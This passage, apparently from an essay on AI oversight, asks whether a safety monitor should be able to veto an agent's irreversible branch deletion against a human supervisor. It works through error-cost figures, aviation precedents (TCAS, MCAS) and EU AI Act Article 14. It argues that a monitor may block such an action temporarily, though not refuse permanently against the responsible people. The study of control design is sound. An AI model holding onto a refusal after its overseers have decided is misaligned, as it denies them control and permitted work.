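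The time lost to each kind of mistake matters as much as accuracy. For the permanent deletion, a needless refusal wastes 10 minutes and a wrong deletion wastes 2,400. If the monitor's verdict is "stop" and the supervisor's is "go", following the monitor is better as long as *r* is above 0.4%. If the monitor's verdict is "go" and hers is "stop", the losses are reversed, and *r* would have to be above 99.6%. There can therefore be good reason to let a monitor block an irreversible action against the supervisor's wishes, but almost never to let it carry one out after she has said no.

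Those grounds are weaker when an appeal is slow. On the figures used earlier, a refusal that holds up all the agent's work overnight is slightly worse than letting the deletion go ahead.

The aviation cases suggest some further conditions, which a veto over the branch deletion meets only in part:

| Condition for machine priority | TCAS | MCAS in the accidents | A monitor's veto on the deletion |
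|---|---|---|---|
| It has better evidence on the disputed point | Yes, faster and coordinated data | No, one false sensor | Only if it can check the server |
| There is no time for people to settle the dispute | Yes, 36 seconds at Überlingen | No, the crews fought it for minutes | No, the branches are safe while people talk |
| Its order is limited in size and duration | Yes | No, it kept repeating | Yes, if it blocks one command |
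| Everyone knows in advance whose order prevails | Since the rules became clear | No | If the operator has told them |
| A person can refuse if obeying is dangerous | Yes, the pilot | Barely | Yes, if the rule's owner is available |

The comparison with TCAS fails on the time limit. A pilot has to follow one order or the other within seconds, so someone must decide beforehand which takes priority, but the decision about the branches can wait. The aviation example therefore supports letting the monitor stop the deletion on its own, but gives little support for letting it refuse permanently. A permanent refusal has to be justified by the colleague's interest or by the decision of whoever is responsible for the server.

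### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and border control. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

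These are powers to reject what a system produces and to stop it. They don't obviously entitle her to make an agent carry out an action that another safeguard has refused, so a veto over the deletion seems compatible with the Article. That might change if the monitor were the high-risk system, because its refusal would then be an output that a human must be able to override. Under the Act, the deployer (the organization that uses the system) also chooses the overseer, and could choose the server's owner instead of the supervisor.

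The Act requires a second human check for one use of AI, identifying people from a distance by a physical feature, such as when cameras match a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either of them can therefore block the action, as with the double veto that did best when mistakes had serious consequences. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where it considers the requirement disproportionate, even though a false match in these cases can do a person great harm.

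Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 will work well for agents. It assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing in real time and that its actions can be halted or reversed. It also places most of the burden on providers. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. But the Act doesn't clearly require them to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. An overseer could therefore have all the powers the Article lists but no realistic chance to use them.

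None of these duties applies yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that only tidies code would usually not count as high-risk even then, so under the Act, the company decides who has the last word on the forty branches.
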